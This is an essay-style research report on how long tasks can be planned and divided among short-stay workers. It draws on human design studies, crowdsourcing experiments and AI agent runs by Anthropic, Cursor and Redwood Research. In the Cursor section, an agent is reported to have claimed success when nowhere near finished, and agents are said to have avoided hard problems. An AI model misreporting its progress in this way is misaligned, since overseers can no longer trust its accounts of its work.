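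Those two experts took about three hours each. Much of what guided them was not specific to indexes. One habitually looked for anomalies, and so noticed that the list might contain the same term twice. The same designer saw that alphabetical order was the obvious way to store the terms, but that putting the most common ones first would be more efficient. Atwood and Jeffries call such habits "policies" and believe a designer applies them to most or all design tasks.

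So general experience of designing software was enough to divide up a small program, but a few programming courses were not. An index is an easy case, though, because it is familiar and the instructions described exactly what the program should do.

In *A Model of Expert Design*, Adelson, Littman and Soloway asked three people to design an electronic mail system, which was less familiar in the early 1980s than it is now. Each had at least eight years of commercial experience and had designed other communications systems, but never a mail system. The design had to be detailed enough for professional programmers to work from, and producing it took nearly two hours.

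The experts spent about ten minutes describing how someone would use the system and another ten on assumptions, such as what kind of terminals people would have. They then spent about 80 minutes turning a rough outline into a detailed design. They repeatedly imagined the unfinished system running. This was easier if every part was equally detailed, so when they thought of a detail too early, they noted it and moved on. One expert refused to finish any part early because he expected to have to change it once he had thought about how people would reply to messages.

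By the measures used for the database move, the longest planning step took at most two hours, and the experts had at least eight years of prior experience. They had done similar jobs, but never this one.

### What experts lose in an unfamiliar field

In 1985 Adelson and Soloway varied how familiar a design task was to expert software designers, and found that the skills the experts could use depended on their experience in the field. When the program was of a familiar kind, they could recall a ready-made plan for much of it. When the program was new but the field was familiar, they had to rely more on imagining the program running. Even that is difficult in an unfamiliar field, because it takes some knowledge of how the parts behave.

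The clearest result comes from a study outside software. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, asked people with varying experience to design an experiment in sensory psychology, the study of senses such as taste. Some were experts at designing experiments but had never worked on the senses.

These experts were still able to divide the problem into parts and solve them in a sensible order because they knew general types of experiment. To find out how well witnesses remember a criminal's face, for example, a psychologist can treat the question as one about recognition and use a standard recognition experiment, which already specifies what to vary and what to measure.

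But their designs were considerably worse than those of experts who knew the field. Schraagen, in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, concluded that their reasoning kept its form but was poorer in content. This makes it hard to judge a plan by reading it. An expert in the wrong field can produce a work breakdown with all the usual parts in the usual order, and the mistakes may be visible only to someone who knows the subject.

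Experience from a more distant field may help even less. In the early 1980s, James Voss and colleagues asked people how they would raise crop yields if they ran the Soviet agriculture ministry. Political scientists who didn't specialize in the Soviet Union still came up with more general subproblems than students did. Chemistry professors, who presumably had plenty of practice planning research, answered much as the students did.

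Field knowledge is also scarce on real projects. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe interviewed people from 17 large projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems* and singled out three problems that hurt productivity and quality: few people knew much about the field the software was for, requirements changed or conflicted, and communication was poor. Someone planning a hospital's billing system needs to know about hospital billing, and most programmers don't.

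All the thinking-aloud studies were small and stopped at the design. Nobody gave the plans to strangers to implement and counted how many of the resulting programs worked. The studies are decent evidence of how people divide up a problem, but weak evidence that a plan made in two or three hours is good enough to follow.

### Discoveries in the middle of planning

Experts also work in a less orderly way than a work breakdown suggests. In a 1990 study by Raymonde Guindon, three professional designers spent about two hours designing the control system for a group of elevators. They often departed from the top-down order. While thinking about the overall structure, a designer would suddenly see how to solve a small part of the problem, or notice something missing from the requirements, and would work on that before returning to the structure.

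For example, someone working out how one elevator chooses its next floor might realize that two elevators could answer the same call. That changes the top level of the plan, because something now has to coordinate the elevators.

The designers in Guindon's study knew a lot about software but still ran into surprises. They built nothing during those two hours, so they found the missing requirements by thinking. A planner who imagines the work in enough detail may therefore learn some of what people say they learn only by doing it.

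This makes it risky to assign the parts too soon, because an agent given only the rules for a single elevator might make the same discovery without realizing that it affects the whole system.

### Thirty-four days for a thesis

Experience doesn't help planners who ignore it. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published experiments on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks have run late. In one experiment, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their honors theses.

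On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days to finish their theses and needed 55.5, or 64% more. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, about a week less than they needed.

These experiments tested how well people forecast duration, not how well they divide up work. A student could list every part of a thesis in the right order and still misjudge the finish date by three weeks. But the two skills are related. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer and less biased forecasts if they first listed the parts of the task.

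Bad forecasts matter more when a planner has to cut the work to fit a worker's time horizon. Suppose a planner estimates a task at 30 hours and gives it to an agent with a 40-hour horizon. If the task takes 64% longer than estimated, or 49 hours, the agent will more likely than not fail. To keep the average task within the horizon, the planner would have to aim for tasks of about 24 hours, which means more tasks and more interfaces between them.

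Buehler and his colleagues also found that the bias largely disappeared when they asked people to recall how similar tasks had gone and to connect those memories to the present one. This kind of experience should be easy to borrow, since a planner who has never written a thesis can look up how long other people's took. It is harder to look up where to divide a project.

### Five minutes for a maintainer, 81 for a contractor

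A planner may know the field well but not the particular project. METR made a rare attempt to measure the effect of this gap by comparing contractors with maintainers. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, recorded how long the maintainers took to fix them, and had outside contractors attempt the same fixes. The maintainers then graded the results by hand, as they would any proposed change.

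They give times for two of the issues:

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script that failed because it couldn't find a file | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 |
| A statistical method that ignored the weights on the data | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |

The contractor's fix for the missing file was as good as the maintainer's. The other fix needed changes before METR could use it, so 113 minutes is an underestimate.

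The ratios are very different, but the extra time is similar, as we would expect if most of a newcomer's extra time is a fixed hour or two spent getting started. Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts at other tasks in their suite. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

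If the extra time an outsider needs to learn the code is fixed, a 16-hour design document would take them perhaps 18 hours. Multiplying the 16 hours by 5 or 18, which gave 80 to 288 hours, would then be far too pessimistic. But a design document involves much more of the code than a small fix does, so an outsider has more to learn first. The real figure is probably between 18 and 288 hours, and two issues from one repository are too few to narrow it down. The comparison also measured repairs, and nobody has run an equivalent one for plans.

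Some of this knowledge should be easy for an AI agent to acquire. An agent can read in minutes code that would take a contractor days, but it can't read knowledge that was never written down. METR's examples of context include a maintainer's memory of past bugs and knowledge of whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. New employees learn such things on the job. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone for AI partly because new hires begin to complete their onboarding around then, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a project as an employee does.

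### A proof divided up within a week

The most impressive example of fast division comes from mathematics. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved a version of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which had been open for more than two decades. It is about sets of strings of 0s and 1s, all of the same length, which one adds digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. Take such a set, A, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members. The theorem is that if

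|A + A| ≤ K × |A|

then at most 2K^12 shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A are enough to cover A. (The bars mean the number of strings in a set, and a subgroup is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members.) Put loosely, a set that grows little when added to itself must be close to a very regular one.

Days after posting the proof, Tao started a project with Yaël Dillies and Bhavik Mehta to translate it into Lean. They wrote a "blueprint", a readable version of the proof split into definitions and small lemmas. Each piece is linked to its Lean version, and a colored graph shows how the pieces depend on each other and which are ready to work on. Within a week of the launch, volunteers had fully or partly translated a significant fraction of the paper. They finished in about three weeks.

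A Lean blueprint, which divides a proof into lemmas, comes close to an ideal work breakdown. Each lemma is stated exactly, so a volunteer can prove it without knowing what it is for, and Lean rejects any incorrect proof. Volunteers who knew little about the overall proof could therefore contribute to a result that few of them could have found.

But a complete human proof already existed. The paper was divided into lemmas, and Tao, who had helped write it, knew why each was necessary. The blueprint made this division finer and more precise. The equivalent in the database example would be writing instructions for a move the engineer had finished the week before. The blueprint took a week, which is a good estimate of how long a planner needs after solving the problem, but it doesn't include the search for the solution.

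The project does show that experience can pass from one person to another. Dillies and Mehta didn't help find the proof, but they could help organize the translation because they had the paper and one of its authors was on the team. The workers needed even less experience. But all of these people borrowed a finished solution, which a planner facing a new project doesn't have.

### Experience inherited from text

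Language models may have a more general way to borrow experience. A human engineer learns from perhaps a few dozen projects in a career, while a model trains on code, manuals, bug reports and accounts of failures from a huge number of projects. The engineer in the database example had to lose a weekend's orders to learn about mismatched records, but a model can learn about them from the many other engineers who have lost data in the same way and written about it.

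Ngo has defended a version of this argument. He thinks that most human knowledge is on the internet, and that models have presumably inferred many intuitions that nobody wrote down. An experienced planner's sense of where to divide a project could be one of them, because its effects are visible in how thousands of finished programs are organized.

The reader who told Ngo about the lidar project was more doubtful and suggested a different measure. In *Deep Work*, Cal Newport judges how demanding a task is by how many months it would take to train a bright recent graduate to do it. For a language model, the reader would replace the graduate with someone who had read the entire internet. That person could plan an online shop at once, but would still have needed a month or two to understand the new kind of lidar. By this measure, a model's inherited experience helps enormously with familiar projects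 but hardly at all with the parts of a project that are new.

What people write about familiar work also leaves things out, including failed attempts. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed up 221 social science experiments whose designs had all passed the same review. About two thirds of those that found no effect were never written up, compared with a few percent of those with strong results. A planner who learns from published papers will see the approaches that worked but few of the ones that didn't. Design documents have the same gap if their writers follow Parnas and Clements in leaving out the wrong turns.

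The other gap is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins's study is stronger evidence than Naur's compiler example because it covers several laboratories, but building a laser takes physical skills that writing most software doesn't.

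Borrowing experience may work best in software. Programmers keep the history of every change, including those they later reversed, and they discuss bugs at length in public, so a model can learn from many more failures there than in laboratory science. This fits Redwood Research's finding that agents were especially good at writing replacements for existing software.

Besides learning from text, models are now trained by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success, so they get some experience of their own, including of failure. Presumably, a computer can score most of these tasks fairly quickly, so the training would teach a model a lot about debugging and much less about design decisions that turn out to be wrong three months later.

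A model that lacks the experience could also acquire it during the project and keep notes. The same reader doubted that this would be enough, arguing that training can give a model abilities that text in front of it can't. The reader's example was that no set of notes would turn GPT-2 into its successor, GPT-3. That is true, but GPT-2 could barely follow notes. A current model is better compared to a capable new employee who gets the project's files, and METR's contractors suggest that such a person is slow at first but far from helpless.

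### Plans for familiar and new projects

An obvious test would have AI systems plan two sets of projects of similar size, one familiar and one new, and give the plans to workers who know nothing else. Nobody appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. The planning puzzles with random names come close, but they list every possible action and its effects, which a planner in an unfamiliar field has to find out.

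Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested plans for new projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They gave 43 researchers ideas for experiments on language models, some written by experts and some by an AI model from 2024. The researchers didn't choose which kind they got, and each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea. Other experts then reviewed the results blind. In an earlier study, experts who read only the proposals had rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones. After execution, scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

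Current models are much stronger. Si and his colleagues also had no set of familiar projects for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether lack of experience caused the drop. But Schraagen saw a similar pattern in experts working in an unfamiliar field, whose designs were well organized but considerably worse than they looked.

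## Whether people given only a short time can divide up a long task

In Si's experiment, one person or model wrote a plan and someone else carried it out. A harder test is to divide the planning among several people too. If every act of planning is short, people who each work briefly should be able to plan and finish a long task together, even if nobody stays long enough to learn all of it. Researchers have tried this with turns as short as 90 seconds.

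### Ten minutes each

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment that Ought ran between September and November 2018. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. After ten minutes, another player who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could check. One player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes.

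The 103 volunteers solved four of the 40 problems they started, but they put in only 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. One person working alone would have needed roughly that long, so the relay would have had to be nearly as efficient as working alone to solve most of them. Ought (2018) also noted in a progress update that some of the players couldn't have solved such problems by themselves.

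In the longest relay, 41 players spent a total of nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, several times the estimate for one person working alone, and still failed. They probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which no player found in their ten minutes.

Players spent many turns catching up. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. They made the most progress when the notes contained a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A newcomer can do a leaf task like this without understanding the rest of the problem.

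Players could learn to leave such tasks for each other, but it usually took them several attempts. At first they tried to get as far as possible in their own ten minutes. It helped more to use part of the turn to tidy the notes and prepare the next player's work. Most people played only a few times, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a practiced team could do.

### Trees of small questions

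Ought also tried something closer to a work breakdown. In its program Mosaic, each player saw one question and could answer it or split it into smaller questions for other players. Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In most sessions, players had about 90 seconds per turn and worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test.

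Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or roughly 6 to 24 times as long. The players finished only a few of them. Ought was still confident that the players could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described dividing up thinking as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to divide tasks and carry them out, and instead had them divide up the job of judging answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives as one reason that any task of interesting complexity needed "extremely large trees of work". Ought expected judging to be easier in many cases. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was being honest about a whole album review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each answer went to another judge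 with the same reading limit.

These trees also grew large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. But the task was harder than an ordinary project in one respect, because one of the experts was always trying to trick the judges.

Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of dividing questions by trying to win. They found some useful tactics, but most applied only to this game's rules. Both players and staff found good methods hard to devise, and Ought came to think that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem. This fits Wentworth's argument that working out how to divide a problem is often the hard part. Even if each person works for only a minute or two, someone may need days to work out how to divide the task. If the same method works for thousands of questions, those days are a small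 part of the total work.

### Whether the workers or the researchers divide the work

Two systems on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small jobs for a few cents, show that who divides a task matters a great deal. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann published the first, Turkomatic, in 2012. The person who wanted the work done described a job, such as writing an essay. A worker could do the job or split it into smaller ones, which other workers could do or split again. Other workers then combined the results.

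Workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful. Results were substantially better when the requester watched the plan develop, changed tasks that had gone wrong and asked for new solutions. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to the workers' lack of context, which led them to make inconsistent or illogical changes. The requester may not have spent long on each correction, but was there throughout and knew what the job was for.

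The other system, CrowdForge, came out in 2011. Its designers, Aniket Kittur and three colleagues, chose the stages of the work themselves. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, for example, one worker listed the section headings, several others each found one fact for a section, and another turned those facts into a paragraph. A computer then put the paragraphs in order.

The researchers made five articles this way, each from 36 small tasks, at an average cost of $3.26 per article. They also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the group articles at 4.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for the solo articles and 3.95 for the Simple English Wikipedia entry. The difference and the samples were small, but it is impressive that dividing the work this finely did not lower the ratings.

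One of the five articles had a bad outline, which affected everything after it. The researchers tested a remedy on another topic by asking workers to combine the best parts of three outlines. Raters preferred the merged outline to an original one 61% of the time.

People can outline an article about a city in a few minutes because they have seen articles with sections on history and getting around. Turning a paper from the journal *Science* into a news story was a harder job. Kittur and his colleagues worked with two professional journalists to divide up the work, and ended up with 31 kinds of task and 262 separate contributions. They first gave workers the paper and asked for its most important point, but that task was too big, and it took them several attempts to find pieces that were small enough.

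The best openings were close to newspaper quality. However, none of the openings or descriptions of the research mentioned the important finding that songs' popularity in the experiment was highly unpredictable. The paper's author said many real reporters had missed it too.

Turkomatic and CrowdForge did different jobs, so the comparison is loose. In both, though, people who had only minutes did much better when someone with more time had designed or corrected the plan.

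### When the plan changes almost as often as the tasks

Fixed plans can also help skilled workers. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) compared teams of experts hired online. Teams given a ready-made sequence of tasks took about 13 hours on average, while those that organized themselves took about 24.

The method worked less well on open-ended projects. In a pilot by Valentine and her colleagues, teams kept failing at such projects because nobody could divide the goals completely in advance. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) studied 22 workers in six teams, each with a web development project and a fixed workflow. The workflows helped the teams coordinate but often stopped them from adapting when they needed to. The paper suggests that this may be a fundamental limit on fixed workflows. Six teams are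 too few to establish that, but Royce and Brooks had reached much the same view from far larger projects.

For their main study, Valentine and colleagues therefore let the plan change. They recruited three leaders from outside the research team and gave each a budget and six weeks. A medical student had an app built for reporting injuries from an ambulance, a group of game makers produced a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture had a website built for planning client workshops. The leaders hired strangers online, usually within 15 minutes, and arranged them in teams, each with its own lead. Anyone could propose a change to the tasks, the roles or the hierarchy, and someone one level up decided whether to accept it.

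All three projects met their goals, and outside experts judged the results acceptable. Altogether, 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The median task took about three hours.

But the average worker put in 35 hours rather than three, because leaders kept rehiring the same people for new tasks, which saved teaching newcomers about the project. The leaders themselves stayed for the whole six weeks. These projects are good evidence that people can build something large out of three-hour tasks, but weak evidence that they could do it if each worker stayed only three hours.

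The three organizations also made 566 changes to their plans, almost one for every task they completed. On the ambulance app, the developers noticed partway through that they couldn't continue without people to build the system behind it, so the leader hired three. When ambulance crews tried an early version, it proved unsuitable for the most serious injuries, so the leader sketched a new design and the team leads turned it into 15 more tasks.

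Team leads proposed 68% of the changes, ordinary workers 22% and the leaders 9%. Most of the replanning was therefore local and didn't require anyone to rethink the whole project. This supports the view that planning can be split into small pieces, as long as the people doing it have worked on the project long enough to see what needs changing. Some workers still wished that their leaders had planned more carefully at the start and changed less later.

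### Measuring a task by how long each person must stay

In an online exchange in April 2026, this question became a way to measure the length of tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher behind Redwood's very large software projects, had estimated that AI agents' 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. A commenter suggested a different measure for agents that can use a lot of computing power. Under this measure, a task's length is the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish it if each person worked on it for T hours and then left.

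The commenter thought that, by this measure, some of Greenblatt's months-long projects might be only a few days or a week long. Suppose the job is to rewrite an existing program that has a full set of tests. A newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the old program handles that case, write the missing code and check that nothing else has broken. Hundreds of people could do this in turn without any of them understanding the whole program. The commenter expected them to make many mistakes where there were no tests and to write code that was hard to maintain, and saw roughly the same faults in the agents' work.

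The measure includes planning, because the team starts without a plan. T has to be long enough for someone to read the notes and then complete the longest planning step, and also long enough for the longest leaf task.

Greenblatt broadly agreed but wanted to limit the total labor. The AI runs he had in mind cost between 1% and 100% of what people would charge for the same task, so an unlimited supply of people was the wrong comparison. He proposed a cap of about 100 times the labor the task would normally take.

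Without a cap on total labor, brute force could make a very hard task look short. In the earlier search problem with 3.5 billion possible sequences, each worker could try one sequence and leave, so T would be about a second. If a skilled person would normally solve the problem in an hour, the cap allows 100 hours of labor, enough to try 360,000 sequences, or about 0.01% of them. The team would almost certainly fail unless someone stayed long enough to find good intermediate goals.

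Greenblatt accepted that the horizon on his projects might be only a few days by the new measure. But he said that an AI system that could match a team whose members each stay a week might speed up AI research a lot, while one that could only do ordinary one-week tasks would have a much smaller effect. The commenter agreed that the effect could be large, but expected such systems to be weaker at learning on the job and to need close human involvement for longer.

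The commenter also thought that dividing these software projects would waste fairly little labor even if each person stayed only a modest time, unlike in the older experiments with very short turns. A simple calculation shows why. Let W be the hours of useful work in a project and r the hours each newcomer spends catching up. Each person then does T − r hours of useful work, so:

people needed = W / (T − r)

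total labor = W × T / (T − r)

METR's outside contractors took about an hour and a half longer than the maintainers on each of two small repairs. If r is 1.5 hours, the 160-hour database move would need:

| Hours each person stays | Hours left after catching up | People needed | Total labor (hours) | Compared with normal labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 320 | 640 | 4 times |
| 4 | 2.5 | 64 | 256 | 1.6 times |
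| 8 | 6.5 | 25 | 197 | 1.2 times |
| 40 | 38.5 | 5 | 166 | 1.04 times |

If each person had only ten minutes, as in Ought's relay, nobody would finish reading. With four hours each, the time lost to catching up seems tolerable, but nobody could finish deciding how to keep the two databases in agreement, which takes 5 hours. At least one person would need 6.5 hours to catch up and make that decision. In theory, a full working day each would be enough.

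The table probably makes the shorter stays look better than they are, because the 1.5-hour catch-up time comes from small repairs, and notes get longer as a project goes on. If catching up took a full day, an eight-hour worker would contribute nothing, while a 40-hour worker would still have four days left. The calculation also leaves out mistakes like the one that survived 41 players.

### Strangers with minutes and professionals with days

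The human experiments mostly tested turns so short that catching up takes most of the time. Ought's relay players were largely strangers with ten minutes each, and the Mechanical Turk workers earned a few cents per task. Their failures are good evidence that very short turns are wasteful, but little evidence about how professionals would do with several days each and a manager who expects proper notes. Buck Shlegeris, who invented the relay game, guessed beforehand that ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns much easier. He also expected that even ten-minute turns would less than double the time needed to build the visible part of an app, where the steps come in an obvious order.

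Human results may also be a poor guide to AI agents. Greenblatt thinks agents are already extremely good, compared with people, at taking in a complicated situation if someone has written it down reasonably clearly. That would reduce the time they need to catch up, though they would still miss anything nobody wrote down. They may soon be better than people at leaving notes too.

A more direct test with people would not have to be very expensive, since the three projects that Valentine and colleagues studied cost about $89,000 in total. Someone could repeat one of them with the same kind of workers but make everyone, including the leader, leave for good after 40 hours, and then repeat it with a limit of eight hours. If the projects still succeeded with little extra labor, that would be strong evidence that nobody needs to stay for all of a long project. If they failed only when the leader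 had to leave, the leader's short stay would be a bigger problem than the workers' short stays.

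## What AI agent systems spend on planning

Nobody seems to have tested whether a long project survives when everyone, including the leader, has to leave after a few days. AI agent systems are fairly close to this situation, because many of their agents start with only written notes and stop when their own part is done. Their developers can also log what each agent did and what it cost. These logs are in minutes, dollars and tokens (the fragments of words by which AI companies measure and charge for text), which don't translate directly into human working hours, but they can show how much of a run was spent on planning.

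### A music program from one sentence

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, on Anthropic's website, Rajasekaran (2026) describes giving a group of agents a one-sentence request for a program to compose, record and mix music in a web browser. A planner expanded the sentence into a full specification, and a builder wrote the program. A tester then tried it out and sent the builder a list of faults. The agents went through three rounds of building and testing.

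| Stage | Minutes | Cost | Share of time | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 | $0.46 | 2% | 0.4% |
| First round of building | 127 | $71.08 | 55% | 57% |
| Second and third rounds of building | 73 | $42.77 | 32% | 34% |
| Testing, all rounds | 25 | $10.39 | 11% | 8% |
| Total | 230 | $124.70 | 100% | 100% |

The planning share is far below the roughly 10 to 30% that people spend planning software. But the planner did only part of the planning. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features and general about technical details, fearing that a mistake in a detailed specification would spread into everything built from it.

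An earlier version of the system, with an older model, had a separate stage for detailed planning. The builder worked on one feature at a time, and before each stretch of work it negotiated a written contract with the tester defining what would count as finished. For a program that makes video games, the contract for one of the ten stretches had 27 criteria. When a better model came out, Rajasekaran dropped the division into stretches. The builder of the music program then worked for over two hours straight and settled the details as it went, and the log records all of that thinking as building.

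So the 2% covers only planning at the top of the work breakdown, not the thinking at the start of each leaf task.

The 46 cents were still well spent, because when Rajasekaran removed the planner, the builder started work without a specification and produced a program with fewer features. The faults the tester found in the first round were not planning mistakes. For example, users couldn't drag pieces of music along the timeline, although the specification called for it. Most of the money for the second and third rounds therefore probably went on finishing things already in the plan.

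This was one run, and Rajasekaran calls the result far from professional. Music programs like this have existed for decades, so the model's training data presumably included a lot about what they should contain. A 4.7-minute plan for a kind of program that nobody had built before would be much stronger evidence that planning is short.

### A browser whose plan kept changing

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried using AI agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that hundreds of agents worked on it for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

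Cursor tried several ways of planning the browser before it found one that worked. Lin describes them in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*. Lin began by asking a single agent for a detailed plan and repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent soon lost track and claimed success when it was nowhere near finished. Next, Cursor gave many agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Twenty of them got about as much done as one to three would have, and they avoided the hard problems.

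Cursor then had a planner set out the exact approach and deliverables before other agents started work. This fixed much of the coordination problem, but it was too rigid. Agents discovered problems that the planner hadn't foreseen, and some kept going in the wrong direction until the next round of planning.

In the final design, planning continues throughout the project. A planner at the top is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a planner below it, which can do the same. Each worker is told only about its own task. When it finishes, it sends the planner a note about what it did, what it found and any potential problems. The planner uses these notes to decide what to do next, so the work breakdown grows during the project.

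The top planner stays all week, like the leaders who stayed for six weeks in the study by Valentine and her colleagues. But agents in Cursor's system summarize their history when their memory fills up, and they regularly rewrite their notes. The top planner may therefore be more like a series of planners, each inheriting good notes, than one engineer who remembers everything. If so, the longest planning step could be much shorter than a week, though Lin gives no figures for it.

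An early version of the browser, which couldn't run JavaScript, had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions written by Cursor's staff. For later runs, the staff rewrote the instructions to include explicit limits on how slow the program could be and a list of outside code that the agents must not use. One of these runs also split the program from a single block into many self-contained packages. That left the code badly broken, but the agents had it mostly working again within a few days.

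This is close to Brooks's advice to plan to throw away the first version, except that correcting the architecture took days of machine time instead of months of labor. But people also watched the early runs, worked out what had gone wrong and put those lessons into the later agents' instructions, and Lin doesn't say how many hours that took.

### Planning at 11% and 69% of the bill

In July 2026 Cursor published a second project with better records. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its code, its tests, a working copy or the internet. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries that have known answers, and didn't tell the agents about this test. After four hours, the programs answered between 73% and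 85% of the queries correctly. All of them later reached 100%.

Cursor tried several combinations of models. Lin gives the workers' cost for two of them, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the total for a third. Planning costs follow by subtraction, if everything except the workers' bill counts as planning:

| Planner | Workers | Total cost | Workers' cost | Planning cost | Planning share |
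|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | $411 | $928 | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Over $1,300 | Slightly under $928 | About 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | $9,373 | $1,192 | 11% |

Planning costs were similar across the runs, but worker costs differed by a factor of more than 20. Planning's share of the total therefore depended more on the price of the workers than on how much planning the project needed. In the first run, the workers ran on Composer 2.5, a cheap model, so planning made up most of the cost even though the planner produced only a small fraction of the text. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and over 90% in most.

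The GPT-5.5 run is probably the best of the three to compare with human projects because its planners and workers cost the same per token. Its planning share of 11% is at the low end of the range for human software teams.

The planner also affected how much work was left for the workers. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but its planning bill was slightly smaller, so it must have used less than half as many tokens to plan. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as those that followed Opus's plans, and the finished program had 9,908 lines of core code instead of 4,645. Perhaps Fable's plans left more problems for the workers to solve. If so, Opus's extra planning saved about $900 in worker costs.

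I wouldn't put much weight on a single comparison, however.

 

The agents in these runs chose their own strategies. The Fable run led early, getting about two thirds of the queries right within the first hour.

How the planners worked together also mattered. Cursor gave its older system the same task, models and time, and the programs it wrote answered between 11% and 77% of the queries. In one of the older runs, planners that had no information about each other made different decisions on the same questions, and the program ended up with three separate packages for handling queries. Agents made conflicting changes to the same code more than 70,000 times in under two hours, and Cursor then paused the run. In the new system, planners have to make the design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents, and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. Under these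 rules, the same model produced fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

These rules are about interfaces, and Cursor's staff learned them from earlier failures. The bill doesn't include the work of learning them or of writing the manual. At a page an hour, the manual's 835 pages would take one person about five months to write. It says what the database should do in nearly every situation, and deciding that is often the slowest part of writing a specification. The planners still had to work out how to divide the program into parts, which the manual doesn't explain. But SQLite's code is public, and the models had probably seen it in training.

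In another large project that The Decoder mentions, 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the work of translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days, for about $165,000. This project also had a ready-made specification, because the old version of Bun already showed what every part of the new one had to do.

### What cheap tests do for a short plan

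Greenblatt's projects at Redwood Research have the lowest ratio of planning to work, with one or two hours spent writing guidance for 3 to 12 months of useful output. The true ratio may be even lower because, according to Redwood Research, he reused much of the guidance on other tasks. But it doesn't include the agents' own planning.

Greenblatt also thinks it would be worthwhile for a person to give the agents 15 minutes of tips every day or so, because agents often lose sight of the bigger picture and make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who hardly knows the project. Ten such sessions would bring the human guidance to at most 4.5 hours, still less than 1% of 500 hours of work. The sessions would also change the planning from one document at the start to many short corrections.

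The guidance could be this short because the agents' automatic tests replaced much of the plan. A mistake that a test reveals within minutes takes little work to correct, so there is little reason to spend hours preventing it.

Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on software that is easy to check and needs no new ideas than on METR's tasks. An agent that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes can in principle continue for as long as the project lasts. He expects the horizon at 90% reliability to be far shorter, more like hours or days.

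He also separates tasks that an agent can check for itself from tasks that only its developers can check, for example with an answer key they use in training. He thinks performance differs much more between these two groups than between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, having tests during the work helps an agent more than having trained on similar tasks with known answers. A design document has no such tests until people start building from it.

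His attempts to automate AI safety research fit this. The agents completed pieces of fairly straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their main weakness was poor judgment, such as choosing a bad option or treating a result as good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

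Two experiments from 2025 took planning out altogether, to see how long AI models could carry out a plan without making a mistake.

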